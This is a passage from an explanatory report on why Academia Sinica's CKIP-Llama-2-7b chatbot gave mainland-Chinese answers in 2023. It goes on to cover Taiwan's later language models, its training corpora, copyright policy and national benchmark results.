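Some of the prompts were ambiguous. "Our country" (我國) means the People's Republic in a mainland text and the Republic of China in a Taiwanese one, and a question about "National Day" may not name a country. This ambiguity makes both answers possible but does not explain why the model gave the mainland one. It also cannot explain the answer to the question from Global Times, which named Taiwan, or the answer about Fudan University, since the question of who made the model has the same answer on both sides of the Taiwan Strait.

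In October 2023, the researcher in charge attributed the model's errors to hallucination, the usual term for fluent but false output from a language model, and added that the team had not designed it for questions about the anthem, national day and constitution. The claim about Fudan fits the term, since it was false and full of invented-sounding detail. But the other errors were too consistent to be guesses. The date, song and leader were all correct for the People's Republic, so the model had evidently learned accurate facts about a different country from the one its users had in mind.

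The fine-tuning data explain this pattern better. Training on mainland questions and answers would lead a model to treat "our country" as the People's Republic. The Fudan answer also reads like a chatbot introducing itself, and such introductions are most likely to appear in dialogue data. If CKIP's data included one, the model could have learned to repeat it when asked about its origin. This is an inference that only the training record could prove.

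An earlier release from the COIG project gives an example of Chinese instruction data from this period. *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes about 63,500 instructions taken from mainland school, university-entrance and civil-service examinations, with politics and history among the main subjects. Another 19,470 samples were specific to users in China. A separate set of 3,000 samples was meant to represent values shared across the Chinese-speaking world. The team generated this set from 50 examples chosen by hand, leaving out political propaganda and disputed claims.

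That filter would probably not have prevented CKIP's problem even if the team had applied it to everything, because in a mainland textbook the statement that National Day is 1 October is an ordinary fact. Ordinary mainland exam papers and encyclopaedias are enough to explain the chatbot's answers on the national day, anthem and leader, though Radio Free Asia described its answers as Chinese government propaganda and mentioned new Chinese rules that require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line.

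### The origin of dolly-15k

Dolly-15k is an American dataset, although the inquiry report and a later article by Global Voices, an international network of writers, treat it as a mainland one. Databricks, a software company based in San Francisco, publishes the original in English. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, thousands of Databricks employees wrote the records, which cover tasks such as brainstorming, classification, answering questions and summarising. Zhang and colleagues also list it as an English dataset of 15,000 instructions written by people.

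The inquiry report cites *dolly-15k-chinese-guanacoformat*, the Chinese version that a user called Elliot4AI uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The name of its data file begins with "databricks", which suggests that it was translated from the English original. Translation into mainland Chinese could have introduced mainland vocabulary, but the Databricks employees who wrote the original are unlikely to have written that Xi Jinping is "our" leader or that a chatbot came from Fudan. COIG-PC, the other fine-tuning dataset, is a much more likely source of these answers.

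### Could Atom-7B have contributed?

Some of the answers may also have come from Atom-7B's training, which preceded CKIP's own. Its developers used news, announcements and encyclopaedias from the Chinese web, which often mention the mainland's national day and leader. Lee Yuh-jye, an Academia Sinica researcher and member of the inquiry, gave a similar explanation in an article carried by the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, pointing to Chinese web content that the chatbot had been exposed to through Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on English text, so that content more likely came through Atom-7B.

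CKIP's further training on Traditional Chinese would not necessarily have erased what the model had learned earlier. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7b. After continued pre-training on Traditional Chinese, the model's knowledge was unaffected, but the model became less reliable and repeated itself more. The experiment did not involve Atom-7B or questions about Taiwan, so it shows only that earlier knowledge can survive this kind of training.

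A more direct test would put the same questions to Atom-7B, then to CKIP's model after pre-training, and again after fine-tuning. If Atom-7B already answered "1 October", CKIP's fine-tuning data could not be the only cause. The fine-tuning data would be the cause if the mainland answers appeared only after that last stage. Atom-7B, at least, can still be tested, because its official download page, FlagAlpha's *Atom-7B*, offers the model under the Apache 2.0 licence.

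### Why CKIP used mainland data

According to the inquiry report, the researchers chose their data because building a Taiwanese dataset would have meant dealing with copyright and personal data, while datasets from elsewhere were available under free licences. CKIP's own Sinica Corpus, for example, has a non-profit licence. COIG-PC was far easier to use because BAAI permits both research and commercial use, and the Apache 2.0 licence applies to any part of the dataset without its own licence.

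Legal risks remained despite the free licence. BAAI's terms of use for COIG-PC state that the original owners keep their rights and that people who go beyond the original terms may be liable for infringement. BAAI does not guarantee that the data are accurate or free of personal information, and it tells users to screen them carefully. CKIP did not have to collect and clear its own data, but it still needed to check what it had downloaded.

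Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, said that the researcher had simply converted the Simplified Chinese data into Traditional characters. Liu Yu-cheng, a sociologist at Soochow University in Taipei, objected in an interview that converting the characters leaves the mainland's wording unchanged (陳, 2023, *AI的價值觀*, "The values of AI").

For example, a converter turns the mainland sentence 国家主席是习近平, "the state president is Xi Jinping", into 國家主席是習近平. Every character is now correct in Traditional Chinese, but 國家主席 is still the mainland title (Taiwan's president is 總統), and the sentence still names Xi.

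Better software can also swap vocabulary, but swapping words cannot correct the viewpoint. Changing "1 October" to "10 October" throughout would make many true statements about the People's Republic false. To get Taiwanese answers, developers have to remove or relabel such material and add text written from a Taiwanese perspective.

### The dispute over responsibility

Academia Sinica said CKIP-Llama-2-7b was an interim result of individual researchers' work, not an official product. It said the model was not meant to be a Taiwanese ChatGPT and had nothing to do with TAIDE, the government's project to build a Traditional Chinese model. Liao said the researcher had been "keen to speed things up" and, in the spirit of open-source software, had released the program before it was fully tested so that the public could help test it.

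The small budget makes it believable that the model was an experiment. But CKIP had presented it as more than a tool for historians. In an editorial on 16 October, Taipei Times (2023) pointed out that Academia Sinica had recommended the model for commercial use, customer service, translation, text editing and teaching Chinese. Someone using it for any of these could easily have asked about Taiwan's national day. The public test page also accepted questions on any subject, so the researchers should have expected some about Taiwan.

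Politicians from both main parties treated the incident as a security matter. Fan Yun, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, called it "an information security issue and an issue of cognitive warfare", a term for attempts to influence what a population believes. Sean Liao of the Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with Beijing, worried that data could be entering Taiwan's systems unnoticed, which he considered more dangerous than TikTok, as Global Voices reported.

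CKIP itself chose, downloaded and converted the public datasets. The known facts therefore do not support the term "cognitive warfare", which suggests that somebody in China aimed these answers at Taiwan. Sean Liao's concern fits the facts better, because the researchers released the model without finding out what it had learned from those datasets. A chatbot with Academia Sinica's name on it could mislead students or customers whether or not anyone intended it to.

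Other critics focused more on how Taiwan could avoid a repeat. Keanu Hsieh, who runs a social enterprise in technology education, argued that Taiwan should treat local-language datasets as an investment in national defence. Tsai Ming-shun, an AI expert, urged the government to spend more on language models and data. The Taipei Times editorial made a similar case but acknowledged the expense and doubted that private companies would pay. The withdrawal also prompted the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, to investigate the shortage of Traditional Chinese training text.

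### The inquiry's proposals

In October 2023 Liao promised an audit mechanism to prevent similar problems. The inquiry report of June 2024 included proposals on consent or notice, disclaimers and disclosure. Visitors to the test page could have learned from a disclaimer that they were using an unfinished research model, and from a plain-language disclosure of the training data that the model had learned to answer questions partly from mainland material. Neither measure would have corrected the model's answers, because that would have required different data or more testing before the release.

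Most members of the working group opposed ethics rules specific to generative AI. It is unclear whether Academia Sinica has adopted the proposals they did make. Members of the inquiry took part in Academia Sinica's *Generative AI Governance Workshop* (2025), where talks included one on TAIDE in public administration and another on language models and shared digital resources. The institution was therefore still discussing the subject a year later, but the workshop is not evidence that researchers must now follow new rules when they release a model.

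## Taiwanese language models and training corpora, 2023 to 2026

The government's TAIDE project (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine) began in April 2023, six months before CKIP withdrew its chatbot. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) started TAIDE to counter bias in international models and to take account of Taiwanese culture and values, as Yang reported in *NSTC releases new AI language model*. The chatbot incident later led to a Control Yuan investigation, which probably helped bring about a new national training corpus.

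### Links between TAIDE and CKIP

Although Academia Sinica described the two projects as unrelated, several of its researchers worked on TAIDE. Lee Yuh-jye, who also sat on the inquiry into CKIP's chatbot, was TAIDE's chief convener, according to NCHC. According to TAIDE's team list, Huang Hen-hsen is in charge of building the basic model. Huang works at the Institute of Information Science, one of the two institutes that founded CKIP. Chuang Tyng-ruey, from the same institute, took part in TAIDE early on. Two other prominent members, Wu I-chen and Tsai Tzong-han, are listed as university professors.

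The list includes neither Wei-Yun Ma, CKIP's head, nor Keh-Jiann Chen, and TAIDE's accounts of its models do not mention CKIP's segmenter, dictionary or corpus. The usual programs for building a vocabulary find frequently recurring strings without a segmenter, though one could have helped TAIDE choose common words to add.

CKIP had trained its BERT and GPT-2 models on Central News Agency reports, and TAIDE's team also approached the agency for text. The agency, though part of the public sector, asked for payment, while the commercial news site ETtoday offered its text for free.

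### How TAIDE adapts a foreign model

Like CKIP's chatbot, TAIDE starts from an open-weight foreign model. Its developers first extended the vocabulary, adding 24,720 Chinese characters and common words according to National Taiwan University's *TAIDE*. Llama 2 splits a character missing from its vocabulary into three bytes, each a separate token. Once added to the vocabulary, the character takes one token, as can a two-character word such as 天氣 ("weather"). The model can then read and write the same text in fewer steps, but it has to learn to use the new entries during continued pre-training.

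The team used only text it had permission to use, and it negotiated that permission with government bodies and publishers one at a time. Continued pre-training of the version based on Llama 3 used 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and 2,336 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The team finished training and basic testing in four days, which would take about 24 chips running continuously.

Fine-tuning focused on five office tasks: summarising, writing letters, writing articles, translating Chinese into English, and translating English into Chinese. The NSTC told the Control Yuan in November 2024 that TAIDE's 8-billion-parameter model performed almost as well on these tasks as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and far better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These were the project's own results on tasks it had trained for, so they are weak evidence of TAIDE's general ability.

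| Release | Model | Starting point | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 | First public release |
| 29 April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 | Newer starting model |
| 11 February 2025 | Llama3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 | Handles about 131,000 tokens at once, up from 8,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Google's Gemma 3 | Better at office tasks and long conversations |
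| 13 February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Gemma 3 | More training on Taiwanese culture, geography and history |

The 2026 version added "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that uses a smaller amount of high-quality text. This stage was partly meant to remove phrasing that sounded translated. This version is the newest model on TAIDE's Hugging Face page. In June 2026 NCHC began offering computing time, a software platform and workshops to organisations that want to use TAIDE, the Central News Agency reported.

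TAIDE's reliance on foreign models also affects its timing. Meta updated Llama several times in the ten months between TAIDE's second and third releases. Yao Chin-min, NCHC's deputy director general, said Taiwan could not follow every update and had to judge whether each one justified retraining. By then users had downloaded TAIDE more than 170,000 times, according to PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times*.

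### Taiwan-LLM, Breeze and Project TAME

Other Taiwanese teams used the same general method with different data. Researchers at National Taiwan University built Taiwan-LLM in 2023 by training Llama 2 further on about 35 billion tokens and then fine-tuning it on Taiwanese conversations. In 2024, MediaTek Research released Breeze-7B, which started from the French model Mistral-7B and added about 30,000 Traditional Chinese entries to the vocabulary. MediaTek Research had earlier built BLOOM-zh with CKIP researchers, so Breeze has the closest institutional tie to CKIP among the later models, though this does not show that it reused CKIP's data or software.

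The founders of Project TAME (Taiwan Mixture of Experts) included the chemical company Chang Chun, the electronics makers Pegatron and Unimicron, Chang Gung Memorial Hospital and National Taiwan University. They supplied nearly 500 billion tokens from their specialist fields, according to Madjar in *New traditional Chinese LLM beats GPT-4o*. The model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89% of the human candidates on Taiwan's bar exam. Law is a favourable subject for a local model because Taiwanese statutes differ from those of other places where people write Chinese.

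### The Control Yuan's investigation

In an April 2025 investigation report, the Control Yuan blamed the cabinet and the Ministry of Digital Affairs for the shortage of Taiwanese training text. TAIDE had obtained 58 datasets from the public sector, 13 of them periodicals. Only two were on the government's open-data platform in full: a glossary from the Ministry of Finance and a list of tourist attractions in Tainan. For the rest, the platform had only titles, links or partial contents, or nothing at all. The investigators compared this to the historian Ray Huang's description of Ming dynasty transport, which had countless short supply lines and nobody organising them.

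The platform had more than 50,000 datasets, but most were statistics and lists, which are of little use for teaching a model to write. After a meeting in August 2023, the ministry gave TAIDE's team about 1,692 datasets. The team used none of them, and the ministry did not know this.

Copying text from government websites was not a simple alternative. The ministry checked 186 sites and found four whose owners had given up copyright entirely: the ministry itself, two of its agencies and Yunlin County. The share of reusable sites is probably higher than 2%, since some other licences allow copying with credit to the source. But many pages did not mark which material the licence did not cover. Outside contractors or researchers sometimes owned the text, so TAIDE's team still had to ask each agency.

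The investigators also criticised TAIDE's staffing, which fell from six full-time engineers and 32 part-time staff in the first stage to two and 22 in the second. The investigators warned that companies could choose commercial services that need no installation over TAIDE. However, of the 60 companies that the ministry gave access to computing power in 2024, 22 chose to fine-tune TAIDE.

The only official guidance on copyright was a letter that Taiwan's intellectual property office had issued in June 2023. The office explained that training a model involves copying, so developers need permission unless the copying counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case. A developer therefore cannot know in advance whether a large collection is lawful. The office preferred to wait for other countries' courts and legislatures. Liu Ching-yi, a legal scholar at Academia Sinica, objected that those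 countries were already building and using the technology while they argued about it. Chang Chung-hsin of Soochow University suggested a statutory licence, which would let developers use works without permission if they paid.

### The government's response

The Ministry of Digital Affairs replied that the open-data platform served general needs and did not collect data for particular users. But it was drafting a law to make data easier to release and to protect the officials who released it. The ministry also planned a collection of news text donated by publishers. The NSTC said that TAIDE focused on its five tasks and was not meant to compete with commercial models.

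Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025. A basic act sets general duties and leaves the details to other laws. The draft published in 2024 would have required the government to set up ways of sharing and reusing data, and to improve the quality and quantity of training data while protecting cultural diversity and intellectual property. But the ministry's data bill was still under cabinet review when the Control Yuan closed its case in April 2026.

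The copyright rules had not been relaxed by October 2026, according to the Business Today article *讓AI讀書算犯法？* ("Is it a crime to let AI read?"). The article describes a doctoral student at National Taiwan University who took Traditional Chinese text from an American open-source site and shared it for free. The collection included 140,000 Central News Agency reports, and the agency filed a criminal complaint in July 2025. The two sides settled, and the student apologised and took down the whole collection. The founder of Taiwan.md, a site that publishes articles about Taiwan for AI models to read, said the team now rejects any text with a doubtful copyright status.

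### The Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus

The ministry opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus in December 2025 with 600 million tokens. "Sovereign AI" means AI that a country builds or controls itself. A year later the corpus had 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets from over 200 government bodies, according to a ministry statement in 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). The Control Yuan credits its own investigation for the corpus. The investigation probably helped, though the ministry had begun work on AI training data while it was still under way.

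About 3.5 billion of the tokens, or 54%, came from the Ministry of Environment and cover subjects such as water quality and climate. The Sinica Corpus had a target for each topic, whereas the new corpus depends on what each agency can release. The new corpus is therefore much larger but less representative of how people in Taiwan write. In October 2026, only about 1% of its text came from private sources, according to Business Today. These sources include transcripts from a Taiwanese Hokkien television channel and literary magazines from an e-book company. The government also added about 20 million tokens on Hakka language and culture in July.

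Academia Sinica contributed 6.2 million tokens in the first half of 2026. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists the contents as policy recommendations, research highlights, popular science, material from the Institute of Taiwan History and a newsletter on research ethics. The list does not include the Sinica Corpus, which has a restrictive licence.

SETN reported that 59 people and organisations had applied to use the corpus by August 2026. The ministry names TAIDE and Google among the applicants, so Academia Sinica's texts may yet reach TAIDE through the corpus. The corpus could also help foreign models as much as Taiwanese ones. That may be good for Taiwan, since far more people are likely to use Google's models than TAIDE.

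Comparing these collections with the Sinica Corpus requires converting words to tokens. The sentence 今天天氣真好, for example, has four words and six characters, so a model that reads one character at a time would need six tokens, or 1.5 per word. At that rate, the 11.2 million words of the Sinica Corpus would come to about 17 million tokens. The real ratio depends on the text and the model's vocabulary, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

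| Collection | Tokens | Size relative to the Sinica Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sinica Corpus 4.0 | about 17 million | 1 |
| Academia Sinica's texts in the national corpus | 6.2 million | 0.4 |
| National corpus, December 2025 | 600 million | 36 |
| National corpus, December 2026 | 6.5 billion | 385 |
| Training text for TAIDE's Llama 3 version | 43 billion | 2,500 |
| Project TAME | nearly 500 billion | 30,000 |

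Even after a year of growth, the national corpus is less than a sixth the size of the text TAIDE used in 2024, though TAIDE's figure may count repeated text more than once. The corpus is too small to train a large model from scratch and is better suited to continued pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

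### Does Taiwan need its own models?

The ministry's own tests support the objection that foreign models now handle Taiwanese material well. In September 2026 it published results for 188 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 second and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro third (吳, 2026, *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*). A model from the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth, and two other Taiwanese developers, APMIC and the Hon Hai Research Institute, had models in the top 20.

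The test used Chinese and social studies questions from the past five years of Taiwan's university entrance exam. A third part covered "Taiwan values", meaning views shared by Taiwan's main parties but not by China's government. One example was whether the media should hold the government to account or speak for it. The models' training data may have included past exam papers, which would raise their scores. Exam questions also do not show what a model writes in response to open-ended questions.

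Lin Yi-jing, the digital affairs minister, argues that a model usually takes on the viewpoint of the country that trained it. This fits what happened to CKIP, but the American models' lead suggests the problem is smaller for them, at least on this test. A local model may still do better on values alone. Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that APMIC announced its model had come first on that measure in a May evaluation.

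Cost is a better argument for local models. Yating's model has 30 billion parameters, while Lin put the top three models at more than a trillion each. A smaller model uses less electricity and can run on an organisation's own computers, which matters to agencies that cannot send data abroad. Lin pointed out that a server is subject to the law of the country where it is located. But an agency could get the same legal protection by running an unmodified foreign open-weight model in Taiwan, so legal protection alone is not a reason to train a model there.

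The case for local training is stronger for Taiwan's smaller languages. *SARC-Taigi-LLM-27b (Taiwanese LLM)*, a Hugging Face page for a Taiwanese Hokkien model, reports results for two sizes of Gemma 3 on 1,000 reading questions. Continued pre-training raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 80.3% to 88.3% and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 86.2% to 92.3%. The smaller model with local training therefore scored higher than the larger one without it.

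A model with local knowledge can still go unused. A team at the National University of Tainan used TAIDE for a school chatbot that teaches Taiwanese Hokkien and English, after a translation model from Meta had handled local expressions poorly. *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* (Thian, 2026) found that the first obstacles in the classroom were a complicated login and teachers' fear of extra work. The team replaced passwords with codes on scratch cards. It is also moving the models onto local computers so that lessons do not depend on NCHC's servers.

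Access to foreign models is another concern. The blogger iamhlb (2026), in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉* ("When Fable was switched off overnight"), writes that a US export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for more than two weeks. iamhlb recommends that Taiwan keep its own text and tests so that it can move to another model. TAIDE has already switched once, from Llama to Gemma. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, but TAIDE still depends on foreign companies to release new ones. It does not meet the strict definition of sovereign AI that Chang Chung-hsin (2025) gives in *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能*, which rules out foreign control of the key technology as well as the data.

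Taiwanese developers at the September announcement accepted that they did not need to match the large foreign models in everything and preferred to build products for fields such as law and finance, as 邱 (2026) reported in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*. Private money is also funding broader work. The electronics maker Wistron has promised three years of support for an open-source Traditional Chinese model, according to Lee (2026) in *Wistron backs Taiwan open source AI model and boosts compute for startups*. The TAIONE Open Source Foundation, which opened in July 2026, plans to spend NT$300 million over three years, a thousand times the reported budget of CKIP's chatbot. The money is meant for AI engineering, training and business use, as Jing (2026) reported in *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million*.
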